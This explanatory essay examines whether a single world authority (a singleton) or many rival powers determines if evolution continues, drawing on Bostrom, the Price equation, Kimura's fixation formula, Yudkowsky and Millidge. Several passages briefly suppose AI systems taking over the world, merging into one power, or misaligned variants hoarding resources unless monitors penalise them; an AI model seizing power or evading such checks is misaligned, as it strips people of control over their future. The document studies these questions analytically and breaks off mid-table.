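# Singletons and worlds of many actors: when evolution continues and when it can be controlled

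## What a singleton is and what counts as a world of many actors

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A world of many actors has several independent powers at that level, none of which can overrule the rest. The world so far has had many actors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), humankind has arguably never lived under one common political authority.

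The distinction comes from writing about the long-term future. It matters there because competition, over long periods, fills the world with the types that spread fastest. Rivals for territory, wealth or influence may have to adopt whatever wins, even if none of them wanted it. A power without rivals could perhaps halt or direct this process, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2004 that only such a power could.

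### Bostrom's definition

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) took the word from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. He gave the agency at the top of a singleton two powers. It can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and it can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The agency need not use either power. Bostrom imagines, for example, a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any human mind) that guarantees security but that people hardly notice from day to day.

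The definition covers arrangements with little else in common. A democratic world republic could qualify, as could a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nothing else was strong enough to threaten or thwart, or a computer copy of a human mind that enhanced itself and took over the world. Bostrom also lists two forms that need no ruler. In the first, all sufficiently advanced individuals and cultures might come to hold the same basic values, and the values and their holders would together make up an "agency" in a broad sense. In the second, a single moral code might spread because it enforces itself. Its followers treat each other preferentially, so once enough people have joined and can tell who complies, it is in everyone else's interest to join too. Bostrom counts such a code as a singleton only if it prescribes enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across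 world society.

Singletons without a ruler fit the definition less easily. According to a wiki entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, humanity need only behave roughly like a coherent agent, and by that standard the world may already be partway there. *Can Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, points out that many policies now converge strongly without a world government, because the elites who set them share one culture. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives the example of human cloning, on which very different countries have similar rules. But nobody could force a large, well-armed state to stay in this consensus, so today's convergence falls well short of Bostrom's first power. Shared values would provide that power only if people were also willing and able to enforce them.

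A singleton may contain many agents who disagree. Bostrom compares it to a liberal democratic state, whose citizens pursue incompatible goals under one government. The inhabitants of a singleton, or their elected representatives, could decide what it does. The singleton has final authority over their disputes, and no party can win by going outside it.

The definition is stricter about outside powers. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations existed within reach. Earth's government could not overrule the colonies, and they might one day threaten or outgrow it. Several singletons could exist in the same universe if they were too far apart to affect one another. A world order can therefore stop being a singleton without any internal change, because a colony declares independence or an alien civilisation arrives. Assadi credits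 Lukas Finnveden with observing that the problem of competition returns each time civilisations from two planets meet.

In Bostrom's account, all these forms can solve global coordination problems, in which each party acts sensibly for itself and all end up worse off. Bostrom's examples include arms races, a race to colonise space that uses up the resources there, and evolution towards outcomes that nobody wants. The drawback is that a whole civilisation's fate depends on one government. A bad singleton has no neighbours, whereas a badly run state today loses people and perhaps territory to its neighbours and can copy their inventions or reforms.

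Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, partly because human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and beyond. Assadi reports the same trend but notes that no state has ever ruled the whole world and no organism has included all of life, except perhaps at life's very beginning. A world government also might not last. Even one that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny part of the time the Earth can still support life.

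### A world with no common superior

Scholars of international relations call the absence of anyone on top "anarchy", but the word can confuse because it has other meanings. Lechner (2017), in *Anarchy in International Relations*, distinguishes the lack of a common superior from chaos or disorder, and both from the horizontal relation between nominally equal sovereign states. A many-actor world is one without a common superior. It may be peaceful and full of rules, and its powers may be very unequal. Donnelly (2023), in *Anarchy*, argues that if we know a system has no government, we know one way in which it is not ordered, but we still don't know how it is ordered.

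International relations scholars call a world with one centre of power unipolar, one with two bipolar, and one with more than two multipolar. Some authors use "multipolar" for anything above one, as a wiki entry on the EA Forum (2021) notes. The looser use is more convenient here because two powers that cannot overrule each other already make a world of many actors.

These definitions don't determine how much freedom or variety exists below the top level. A world republic could contain thousands of faiths and a great variety of firms and ways of life and still be a singleton. Two totalitarian empires that each imposed one creed and one way of living would form a many-actor world, although hardly anyone in it could do as they pleased. The word "decentralised" can mislead because it can describe either the top of a society or what lies below it.

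A world with many agents is easily mistaken for a world with many top-level actors. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) divides futures with many AI systems into an "oligopoly" of a few competing AIs, which one can study with game theory, and a "fully diluted" world of almost countless AIs, which calls for the large-population tools of economics and evolutionary theory. This division is useful, but the post's diluted world includes an organised market economy. If human governments can still enforce their laws on every trader in that market, the governments are the top-level actors, however many AIs are trading.

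| Arrangement | Who can overrule whom | Kind of world |
|---|---|---|
| World dictatorship or dominant machine | One agency overrules everyone | Singleton |
| World federation | A common government overrules its members on shared matters; they run local affairs | Singleton, if no member can defy it or break away |
| Treaty system | Common bodies offer or withhold benefits; members can refuse or leave | Many actors |
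| A few rival powers | Each rules its own domain and none rules another | Many actors, few in number |
| Millions of free agents | No one overrules anyone | Many actors in the extreme |

The hard cases lie between the federation and the treaty system. *New Thinking on an Old Dream* describes a spectrum of possible world governments, with the existing United Nations at the very low end and, at the high end, a federation whose relationship to its member nations would be like that of the United States government to the fifty states. A singleton begins somewhere on that spectrum, but nobody can say exactly where. Assadi admits not knowing whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation, between 1781 and 1789. The International Atomic Energy Agency is easier to place because it cannot use force against a state that defies it. It helps countries with civilian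 nuclear power and withholds that help from those it finds to be seeking weapons in breach of the non-proliferation treaty.

Being a top-level actor can also be a matter of degree. *After Anarchy?* (2025), an essay on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, describes how scholars have turned to studying hierarchy among states, in which some are subordinate to others even though all are nominally sovereign. A client state that its patron can always overrule is not really a top-level actor. A count of sovereign states may therefore overstate the number of independent powers.

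### Selection, levels and fitness

Selection is change in a population that happens because some heritable types multiply or grow faster than others. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals differ, their differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring tend to resemble their parents in this success. While these conditions hold, the population will change, whatever its members are made of and however inheritance works. Lewontin allows for cultural as well as genetic inheritance, and copying software would also qualify.

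Scarcity is not one of the conditions for selection. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. So wealth alone would not end selection.

Lewontin illustrates the mechanics with an experiment by Spiegelman and colleagues, in which RNA molecules multiplied in a simple mixture of raw materials and a copying enzyme. When the experimenters added a chemical that interferes with copying, the ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. Starting from equal numbers and with enough supplies, that difference would produce about 1,400 mutants for every ordinary molecule after 41 minutes. Without the chemical, both types doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage.

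The rule that determines how fast each type multiplies is the *fitness function*. Spiegelman's group changed it by adding a chemical. In a society the environment sets part of the rule and institutions set the rest, through laws and taxes for instance, and this is the lever Bostrom has in mind when he writes that a singleton could deliberately reshape the fitness function for its population. (Chance also shifts the mix of types, which biologists call *drift*, and chance counts for more when there are few actors.)

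A *level of selection* is the kind of unit among which selection acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* uses "interactor" for such a unit, meaning an entity that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole, with the result that some types replicate more than others. Selection at one level can work against selection at another. In Lewontin's example, a mutant particle displaces the normal particle inside the fungus *Aspergillus*, but a fungus left with only mutants dies. Selection among particles therefore favours the mutant, while selection among whole organisms favours the normal form. Persons, firms and states can also be units. States seldom have offspring, so growth in territory, wealth or population has to stand in for reproduction.

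A singleton has no rivals at its own level, but beneath it there may be billions of people or machines that vary, multiply and pass on their traits.

An *emulation* is a software copy of a particular human brain that behaves as that person would. Emulations recur in this literature because they would meet Lewontin's conditions at the speed of computers. A copy would inherit nearly everything from its original, including skills and memories, and would need no childhood. Assadi expects that digital minds that are easy to copy and modify could evolve rapidly under uncontrolled competition, most obviously towards being better at their jobs.

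### Three claims about singletons and evolution

Arguments about singletons often run together three claims that can be true or false separately:

1. A singleton is necessary to control evolution.
2. A singleton is sufficient to stop evolution.
3. Many top-level actors are necessary for evolution to continue.

Cases as different as star settlers, living bodies, historical states and laboratory populations test each of them, and a case that counts against one may not count against the others.

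Assadi challenges the claim that only a singleton can control evolution, naming two other conditions that might be enough. Independent powers might coordinate strongly enough to rule out practices that are advantageous but unwanted. Or defence might become so much easier than attack that each community could ignore its competitors and live as it liked. But Bostrom's broad definition counts even a self-enforcing moral code as a singleton, so any agreement that succeeds in controlling evolution seems to count as one too, which makes the claim true by definition. The claim is testable only under a narrower definition, in which parties that keep their own means of force and could still leave the agreement remain many actors, however well it works. This definition slightly shortens Bostrom's list of singletons.

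The claim that a singleton is sufficient to stop evolution is about what such an agency could do if it tried. LessWrong's *Singleton*, a wiki entry on a forum about rationality and AI, likewise says that a singleton "could hold Darwinian evolutionary pressures in check". Assadi argues more cautiously that a world government would make it possible to avoid an *evolutionary future*, but would not guarantee that it is avoided. In such a future, competition between actors pushes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen. A government might lack the extensive knowledge of the long-run effects of present rules that choosing a future requires.

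Bostrom's two powers do not settle the matter either. An agency can remain supreme while the character of its subjects slowly changes. It is hard to tell from examples like taxation and territory whether the "major features" it controls include the make-up of the population. If they do, sufficiency too becomes true by definition.

The claim that evolution needs many top-level actors goes further, since it implies that evolution would end under a singleton even if nobody tried to end it. Lewontin's conditions don't support this claim. They require a population of units that vary and multiply, whether or not those units answer to a higher authority. Selection can also continue while somebody controls it. Bostrom's superintelligent machine, for example, might run evolutionary algorithms to increase diversity inside its domain. Assadi likewise allows for competition that some actor sets up on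 purpose, as when businesses compete for customers in a future that is not evolutionary overall.

*Is Endogenous Exploration Sufficient* (2026) examines how far a singleton could take this. Its example is AlphaStar, a game-playing AI system whose designers trained hundreds or thousands of separate agents against one another in a virtual league, all within one algorithm and under one overall objective. The post argues that a singleton could certainly generate random variation internally, as mutation does in evolution. The efforts of independent minds, such as entrepreneurs who pursue ideas that everyone else thinks are bad, are harder to reproduce. A singleton would have to let parts of itself explore paths it believes are mistaken, and judge the results by more than one standard, since a single faulty standard would reject the same good ideas every time. It would also have to bring those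 parts back together before they became independent. The post tentatively suggests that this is possible but reaches no firm conclusion, and AlphaStar is weak evidence that a singleton could manage the harder task, because its agents could not leave the league.

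## How many independent actors selection needs

Selection among powers requires at least two, because Lewontin's conditions require a population whose members differ. With two powers, one can displace the other, but it takes many more for small advantages to build on one another, as they did in the evolution of the eye.

### The Price equation

In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published an equation that splits any change in a population's average into a part due to selection and a remainder. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gives the usual form:

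w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is any measurable trait, such as the share of its income that a state spends on expansion. The average of z, weighted by each type's share of the population, is z̄, and Δz̄ is the change in that average between two dates. Fitness, w, is the factor by which a type grows between those dates, and w̄ is the average fitness. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when types with more of the trait grow faster and negative when they grow more slowly. The last term, E(w Δz), is the average change in z within each type's own line of descent, weighted by fitness. It includes copying errors, deliberate reforms and everything else that isn't selection.

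*The Price Equation Since Price* (Mann, 2025) describes three apples with quality 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. A shopper takes the best one, so average quality rises from 0.5 in the shop to 0.9 in the basket. Selection accounts for the whole rise, although no apple reproduced. If the shopper's rough handling also lowers every apple's quality by 0.05, selection still contributes 0.4, the remainder contributes −0.05, and average quality in the basket is 0.85.

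The same arithmetic works for states. Suppose two powers of equal size spend 20% and 40% of their income on expansion, and over a century the first stays the same size while the second grows by half. Average fitness is 1.25, and the covariance between fitness and the share spent on expansion is 0.025. Dividing the covariance by average fitness gives 0.02, so the average share, weighted by size, rises from 30% to 32% even though neither power has changed its policy.

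If there is only one power, its fitness and trait are the averages, so the covariance between them is exactly zero. The same result follows from an identity in Frank's paper, by which the covariance equals the variance in fitness times a regression coefficient (the slope of the trait against fitness). With a single power, the variance in fitness is zero. If that power doubled its spending on expansion, average spending would also double, but the whole change would be in the term E(w Δz).

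This zero applies only to the level with one actor. Frank explains that one can apply the equation again to the members of each group, which splits the remainder into selection within the group and a smaller remainder. For a world government, the remainder contains a covariance for the people, firms or machines it rules. A singleton therefore ends selection among top-level powers as a matter of arithmetic, but selection among its subjects may continue.

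Frank quotes several critics of the equation. Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield consider it a tautology, and Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice to score one goal more than your opponent. Frank agrees that it is a mathematical identity and thinks it is valuable because it separates selection from other change. The one-actor result still holds, because an identity is always true, but the equation alone can't show whether two actors, or two hundred, will evolve very far. It describes a single step. *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013) points out that nobody can repeat that step from the averages alone, because the next one depends on the full distribution of types.

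The standard equation also has no term for newcomers without ancestors. Frank describes an extension by Benjamin Kerr and Peter Godfrey-Smith that adds one. The new term would cover a company founded from scratch, and might cover an alien power arriving in a singleton's territory.

### Yudkowsky's conditions

Perry Metzger, who expected natural selection to continue indefinitely, argued that limited resources and several competing actors able to pass on their characteristics are enough to produce selection pressure. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, replied that the useful question is how much pressure. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, drew from the Price equation a list of what it takes for selection to produce complex adaptations:

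- entities that replicate
- substantial variation in their characteristics
- substantial variation in how much they reproduce
- a persistent correlation between the two
- inheritance that stays faithful over many generations
- frequent births that replace a significant fraction of the population
- many rounds in which all of this remains true

Selection uses up variation as it goes, so the last item implies a steady supply of new variants.

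Corporations meet some of these conditions. They compete for limited resources, and they sometimes produce spin-offs or fail. But much of a company's character comes from its leading officers, who can't be copied into a spin-off. If a company's descendants hardly resemble it after four generations, selection can accumulate over only about that many. DNA, by comparison, picks up about one error per hundred million bases per generation. In Yudkowsky's example, a gene with a 3% advantage can take 768 generations to spread and still be intact for another gene to build on.

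Yudkowsky accepts that corporations undergo selection in a weaker sense, since incompetent ones go bankrupt and the survivors are on average better run. He compares this to selection among stars. We are less likely to see a star that explodes soon after forming, but the surviving stars don't pass their stability on to later ones, so nobody expects stars to have intricate machinery for burning longer. He argues that the intricate features of companies come almost entirely from human intelligence, and that bankruptcy adds only a little information about which designs work.

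Readers raised several objections in the comments on the essay. One suggested that business plans meet every condition on the list, citing Eric Beinhocker's book *The Origin of Wealth*, which treats the business plan as the unit of selection. Another reader doubted this because people copy ideas imprecisely. A different objection was that companies pass on employees, methods, documents and software, much of it in exact digital form, and that the frequencies of these things change over time, which is what biologists ordinarily mean by evolution.

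That last objection seems right about the word, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky's main point. Copying a company's software exactly does little for cumulative selection unless the software is also what makes the company grow. His point matters less, though, for the control of the future than for the origin of complex design. If people design a hundred business strategies and competition removes ninety, the mix of strategies has still shifted, perhaps in a direction none of the designers wanted.

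The list can also be used to work out how to prevent evolution. Yudkowsky discusses a proposal to encrypt the building instructions of self-copying nanodevices (machines built atom by atom) so that changing a single bit would scramble all of the instructions. The devices would then copy themselves perfectly or not at all, so they would have almost no heritable variation. One reader objected that such devices would be at a competitive disadvantage because they would constantly have to decrypt their instructions and could not adapt to new threats. How much this matters depends on whether anyone is free to build unencrypted devices.

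Even the full list of conditions may not be enough for evolution to keep producing novelty indefinitely, because *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution* (2018) holds that the basic Darwinian conditions are enough only for a limited kind of evolution.

### Chance and the number of actors

In a small population, luck can decide which type prevails. Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, derived the probability that a new type will eventually take over completely, which geneticists call fixation. For organisms with one copy of each gene, *fixation of new alleles*, a short online note on population genetics, gives a version that starts from any initial share. If the new type begins as a single individual among N, the probability is

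(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

where s is the new type's advantage, so that s = 0.01 means 1% fitter, and e is the constant 2.718. A type with no advantage takes over with probability 1/N. The table shows how much a difference of 1% changes that.

| Number of actors | 1% advantage | No advantage | 1% disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.505 | 0.500 | 0.495 |
| 5 | 0.208 | 0.200 | 0.192 |
| 100 | 0.023 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
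| 1,000 | 0.020 | 0.001 | less than one in a billion |

Among five actors, a type with a 1% fitness advantage is hardly more likely to take over than a neutral type. Among a thousand, it is about twenty times as likely to take over as a neutral type, although it still fails 98 times in 100, usually because bad luck removes it while it is rare. A larger population also produces more new types. If every actor generates variants at the same rate, takeovers by types with a 1% advantage will be about nineteen times as frequent among a thousand actors as among five, while takeovers by neutral types will be equally frequent in both.

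The number of actors at which selection begins to outweigh chance depends on the size of the advantage. Roughly, the advantage has to exceed one divided by the number of actors, so a 1% advantage needs at least a hundred actors and a 10% advantage needs at least ten. With a 10% advantage among five actors, the formula gives a 0.287 probability of taking over, compared with 0.200 without the advantage.

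A world of few actors still changes through drift. One type eventually takes over, and a slightly worse type does so almost as often as a slightly better one. Drift gives people no more control over the direction of change than competition does, though those who dislike where competition leads might prefer a random direction.

Kimura's formula treats change as continuous, which assumes a large population and small changes. Five actors plainly violate these assumptions, but this makes little difference to the figure for five. McCandlish, Epstein and Plotkin (2013), in *Formal properties of the probability of fixation*, study the exact formula for the Moran process, in which individuals are replaced one at a time. With a 1% advantage among five, that formula gives 0.204. The choice of model matters more in large populations. *Bridging Wright-Fisher and Moran models* (2024) finds that the probability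 runs from about s, when one member is replaced at a time, to about 2s, when the whole population is replaced at once. With the same 1% advantage among a thousand actors, the probability is between 0.010 and 0.020.

The assumption that the advantage stays constant is more doubtful. Kimura also found that when the advantage fluctuates from generation to generation, a type that is better on average can disappear even from a large population. In one of his examples, the average advantage is a tenth of its variance, and a type that starts with a 1% share has only about a 3% chance of taking over. Advantages probably fluctuate among states too, since a way of organising an army that wins in one century may lose in the next.

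States and AI firms also differ from the actors in the model in more basic ways. Their number isn't fixed, and they are very unequal in size. When a state collapses, a copy of its most successful rival doesn't usually appear in its place. AI firms study one another's methods and hire one another's staff, so a winning practice can spread even if the firm that invented it doesn't grow.

The most important difference is that large powers grow. A power with a hundred million inhabitants is less subject to chance than a single bacterium that either divides or dies, because much of the luck in its citizens' lives averages out. If one of five initially equal powers steadily outgrew the others by 1% a year, it would be 2.7 times the size of each after a century and about 145 times after five centuries, with chance playing little part. So the formula probably understates selection among a few large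 powers when growth is steady, and is more accurate when one war or failed investment can destroy an actor.

### One-off sorting and sustained evolution

Two actors are enough for *sorting*, in which one existing type displaces another. Mann's apples and Yudkowsky's stars are both examples. Sorting requires no reproduction or new variants, and it ends when only one type remains, because the variance in fitness is then zero.

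Sorting can still matter a great deal. One reply to Yudkowsky's essay describes a population of self-copying machines, each with a circuit that stops it from copying too much. If one machine passes on a broken circuit, its descendants could multiply without limit. This takes only one step of selection and produces no complex adaptation, yet it could be a disaster. A contest between two great powers could likewise settle the world's institutions permanently, with no further evolution at that level.

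Sustained evolution needs new variants and continuing rivals. Two identical powers could coexist for a million years without any selection between them. If one power eliminates the other, the survivor may keep reforming itself, but no rival is left to outgrow it if a reform fails. Inheritance must also be accurate enough. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) describes an equilibrium in which selection improves a population exactly as fast as transmission errors degrade it, so the average stays the same even though selection continues. States that forget the lessons of each crisis within two generations might be in such an equilibrium.

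The claim that evolution requires many top-level actors is therefore too strong, even for evolution among those actors. Two could be enough if both survived and kept changing, but selection between two rivals tends to leave only one.

### Coalitions against the leader

In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, the transcript of a talk on worlds with many AIs, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2026) gives several reasons why rivals might persist. The first is frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's fitness depends on how common it is. As one species spreads, others gain more by specialising against it, and its advantage shrinks. Plankton compete fiercely in nearly uniform water, yet no single species has replaced all the others. Millidge also points to diminishing returns, to limited energy budgets, which prevent any organism from being best at everything, and to the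 openings each species creates for others.

In Millidge's account, a type's advantage can turn into a disadvantage once the type becomes too common. Kimura's formula does not cover this case, because it holds the advantage fixed. *Moran-type bounds for the fixation probability in a frequency-dependent Wright-Fisher model* (Chumley, Aydogmus and colleagues, 2016) lets fitness depend on the mix of types, but its main results concern selection that favours one of the two groups.

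Millidge calls frequency-dependent selection the "continuum limit" of coalition politics, meaning what coalitions become when there are very many actors and each is very small. The two work differently, though. In a large population, nobody has to recognise the common type as a threat, because whatever works against it spreads by itself. A few strategic AIs would have to notice that one of them was pulling ahead, agree on a response and carry it out. They could act much sooner than evolution does, or fail to act at all.

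When there are a few strategic actors, Millidge's argument depends on the difference between being more powerful than any one rival and being more powerful than all of them combined. If five powers held 30%, 20%, 20%, 15% and 15% of the world's resources, the leader could defeat any one of the others but not all four together. If the leader grew by 3% a year and the others by 2%, it would need about 87 years to match their combined strength. During that time the other four would have a strong reason to unite, though each would prefer that the rest make the effort. An alliance that only waited would eventually lose, so it would have to slow the leader's growth or speed up its own.

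Millidge's essay, which divides many-AI futures into an oligopoly and a "fully diluted" population, draws evidence from multiplayer strategy games such as Civilization. In these games, a strong player tends to provoke an alliance, and play often settles into two blocs of nearly equal strength. Millidge thinks a few AIs could stay in such a balance indefinitely, particularly if growth brings diminishing returns. Games are weak evidence, and Millidge gives some of the reasons himself. Players can talk instantly and mostly care about winning, whereas historical states communicated slowly and wanted other things too.

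Coalitions keep rivalry going, but they don't create new variants. Two evenly matched blocs that copied each other's every move would remain rivals but evolve very little. A coalition meant to protect a world of many actors can also end it, if its members bind themselves so tightly that none can leave and then defeat the power they feared.

Millidge concedes that everything may converge on a singleton anyway. He thinks empires stopped growing mainly because they were hard to coordinate. A pharaoh had to send a general, who might try to seize the throne. An AI could send an exact copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it, and separate AIs might gain more by merging than by trading. He calls the singleton a possible "fixed point", a state that a world can enter but not leave. If it is one, the chance that a world has become a singleton can only rise with time. But its permanence is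 less certain than he suggests, because even the fastest signal takes years to reach another star, and he expects minds that far apart to diverge.

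## Bostrom's argument that only a singleton can control evolution

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) tries to weaken confidence in what he calls the Panglossian view, the belief that evolution will keep leading somewhere good because it has in the past. The past record is poor evidence for this. Suppose life dies out on 99.9% of planets before intelligent observers evolve. Observers on the remaining planets would still look back on an unbroken run of success, so they couldn't infer from it whether the odds had been good. And even if progress so far was almost inevitable, it could stop.

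Bostrom doesn't predict that it will. His claim is conditional: if unchecked competition would remove everything we value, only a singleton could prevent this.

### The two scenarios

In the first scenario, the "Mindless Outsourcers", people make emulations of themselves, and the emulations make many copies. Researchers learn to isolate parts of these minds, such as the part that does arithmetic, and to connect parts from different people. Parts that follow a common standard work together better and earn more. An emulation competing for work therefore starts to buy whatever others do more cheaply. It buys arithmetic first, then language, and finally leaves decisions about its own life to an "executive" module that scans its goals and manages its assets. Some emulations prefer to do their own thinking, much as some people grow their own vegetables, but they are less efficient and lose ground.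 Eventually the society may be rich and intricate but contain nothing that has experiences.

Bostrom thinks a conscious mind on silicon matters as much as one made of neurons. He compares the modules and their networks to corporations and states, which are complex but valued only for the people in them. He admits that the most efficient bundle of abilities might be about the size of a human mind, because a mathematics module may work well only with one particular language module and one particular executive module. But he sees no strong reason to count on this, since human minds evolved under the limits of neurons, which differ from those of software. The scenario also depends on which collections of modules would be conscious, which nobody knows.

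In the second scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", minds remain conscious but give up what people now do for its own sake, such as humour, love, games, art, friendship and sport. Our taste for these things helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. In future, the fittest agents might do nothing but dull, intense work, "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

People disagree about how bad this would be. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which restates the argument, lists reasons why constant work might not be miserable, such as that competition would favour people who like working and that emulations would suffer no injuries. It also quotes Robin Hanson, who compares those who reject such descendants to parents who disown their children, and asks them to first consider how the descendants would see their own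 lives. In the comments, one reader argued that even poor emulations could live in luxurious surroundings without pain or hunger, and another replied that competition would eliminate anyone distracted from work by the luxury. Hanson's advice doesn't help with the first scenario, in which the descendants would have no point of view to consider.

Bostrom calls agents *eudaemonic* if they keep their consciousness and still spend resources on activities they value for their own sake.

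### Fast copying and the return of Malthus

The economist Thomas Malthus (1766–1834) argued that if workers' incomes rose, more of their children would survive, and the larger population would push wages back down. For the last two hundred years living standards have risen instead. Bostrom attributes this to two limits on population growth, neither of which has to last. First, most people want fewer children than they could support, though culture or genes could change this. The Hutterites, a religious sect that rejects birth control, averaged nine children per woman in figures published in 1953. The second limit is biological, because a couple can have only about one child a year and the child takes about fifteen years to mature.

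Emulations can be copied like any other software, so biology would not limit how fast their population grows. Bostrom suggests that it could double in days or less. At one doubling a day, a single emulation would become more than a billion within thirty days. No economy could grow that fast. Settling space would help only for a while, because the volume that ships can reach grows at most with the cube of time, while the number of unrestrained copies grows exponentially. Average income would fall until emulations could barely pay for their own computing and could seldom afford another copy. A state that guaranteed every emulation an income but allowed unrestricted copying would soon go bankrupt.

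*Superintelligence 17*, another post from the same reading group, reports an exception from the 2014 book. The population grows to the limit of its resources if newcomers draw on a common pool, but not necessarily if parents must provide for their offspring from their own wealth. Lineages that copied themselves freely would then become poor, while others could stay few and rich, as long as someone protected their property.

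Small expenses matter a lot when most agents live close to subsistence. An emulation that spends a tenth of its income on music has that much less to spend on computing, so its more frugal competitors can afford to make more copies of themselves.

### Extinction or a shrinking share

Eudaemonic agents can lose in two ways. Their competitors may acquire everything the eudaemonic agents own, so that the eudaemonic agents die out. Or the eudaemonic agents may survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and its wealth keeps falling. If the two groups start with equal wealth, and that of the eudaemonic agents grows at 4% a year while that of their competitors grows at 5%, the eudaemonic agents will own less than 1% of the total after 500 years, although they will be far richer than when they started.

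Bostrom doubts that they could keep their property for ever against much stronger neighbours. But he would regard even a shrinking share as a disaster, because the competitors would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported worthwhile lives. This judgement depends on caring about the total amount of good life. Someone who mainly wants good lives to continue somewhere would find a shrinking share much easier to accept than extinction.

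### Two remedies

One remedy is to prevent non-eudaemonic variants from arising. Technically advanced societies could eliminate most copying errors, for example by comparing each new emulation with its original before running it. But new types can also arise without errors, because minds that exchange modules, add abilities, grow up or meet new ideas can change in ways nobody foresaw. To rule out all such changes, a society would have to forbid experiment and reform, and Bostrom thinks such a static world undesirable in itself.

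Prevention would also come too late, because some people alive today would gladly copy themselves many times and give up leisure if this helped them to spread. Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population. He therefore gives preventive measures, such as laws against building powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values, only a supporting role. In a footnote he suggests a "safety pact" in which an emulation, before altering its mind, copies itself and authorises the copy to reverse the changes if they turn out badly.

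The other remedy is to change the fitness function so that eudaemonic agents can prosper. A government could ban outsourcing, but this would be expensive because outsourcing is the best way to do many tasks. Bostrom prefers taxing outsourcing and subsidising eudaemonic minds. Firms would still outsource where the gains were largest, and the government could set the tax high enough for eudaemonic agents to thrive.

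Such a policy need not eliminate everyone else. Humans benefit from many other species, and eudaemonic agents could likewise benefit from unconscious robots that owned property and produced wealth. Bostrom worries only about agents that reduce the total resources available to eudaemonic life. A robot economy that halved eudaemonic agents' share of wealth but tripled the total would leave them 50 percent richer.

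In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) finds a similar condition in a formal model of humans and AI systems. If AI variants that keep more resources for themselves spread faster, AI systems aligned with humans remain dominant only while misaligned variants reliably suffer some loss. Monitors can impose this loss, as can developers who withdraw a model or customers who abandon it. Independent parties can therefore change a fitness function between them, at least as long as each finds it worthwhile.

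### Why not leave it to the market?

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that a free market would strike the right balance between work and enjoyment in future. The opposing argument is that it might, because people who value eudaemonic life could pay for it, and governments today see no special need to tax investment to encourage people to enjoy themselves.

Property rights may fail to protect eudaemonic agents. Powerful non-eudaemonic agents could seize what others own in a coup, take it little by little, or influence governments to pass laws in their favour. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but because they are less productive, they would probably lose more than they gained. Even perfect enforcement would protect only what somebody already owns, and most of the universe is still unclaimed.

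Agents' values may also change. If one eudaemonic agent in a thousand lost its eudaemonic preferences each year, and no other agents gained them, about 61% would still have them after 500 years and less than 1% after 5,000. To keep their numbers up, eudaemonic agents would need either to almost never lose these preferences or to gain as many converts as they lost.

Finally, the survival of eudaemonic life is a public good, meaning everyone who cares about it benefits whether or not they helped pay for it. A million people might want such life to exist in the distant future, but each knows that one contribution makes almost no difference and so spends the money on something else.

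These are reasons for having some kind of government, but they don't yet show that it has to be a world government, because an ordinary state can tax, subsidise and protect property within its own borders.

### Selection returns among the powers

The step from a local government to a singleton can be set out as follows:

1. By default, agents that give up eudaemonic activities grow faster than agents that keep them.
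2. A power that protects its eudaemonic agents therefore grows more slowly than it could.
3. In a world of many actors, some rival will choose faster growth, and nobody can overrule it.
4. Over time the faster-growing rival takes over, or leaves the protective power with a negligible share of the world's resources.
5. So a protective power in a world of many actors will dwindle, disappear or abandon its policy.
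6. A singleton has no rivals at its own level, so it can afford to grow more slowly.
7. Therefore, if unchecked competition would eliminate eudaemonic life, only a singleton can prevent this in the long run.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) attributes to Dafoe the related view that military and economic competition constrains what happens on a large scale, even where everyone is free to make uncompetitive choices for a while.

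Suppose one power contains two groups with equal wealth. Workers, who do nothing but work, increase their wealth by 5% a year, and eudaemonic agents increase theirs by 4%. If the power transfers 0.5% of the workers' wealth to the eudaemonic agents each year, both groups grow at 4.5% and their shares stay the same. The covariance between type and growth in the Price equation is then zero within this power, so selection between the two groups has stopped.

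An equally large power next to it has only workers, taxes nothing, and grows at 5%. After 500 years, the taxing power's share of their combined wealth has fallen from 50% to about 8%. The covariance has reappeared, now between the two powers.

The taxing power falls behind because half its wealth belongs to agents who grow slowly, not because the transfer itself wastes anything. Its losses therefore depend on how much it tries to protect. The table uses the same growth rates and rival, and assumes that the power adjusts its transfer to keep the eudaemonic share of its wealth constant.

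| Eudaemonic share of the power's wealth | The power's growth per year | The power's share of world wealth after 500 years | After 1,000 years | Eudaemonic share of world wealth after 500 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.5% | 8% | 0.8% | 4.2% | 0.4% |
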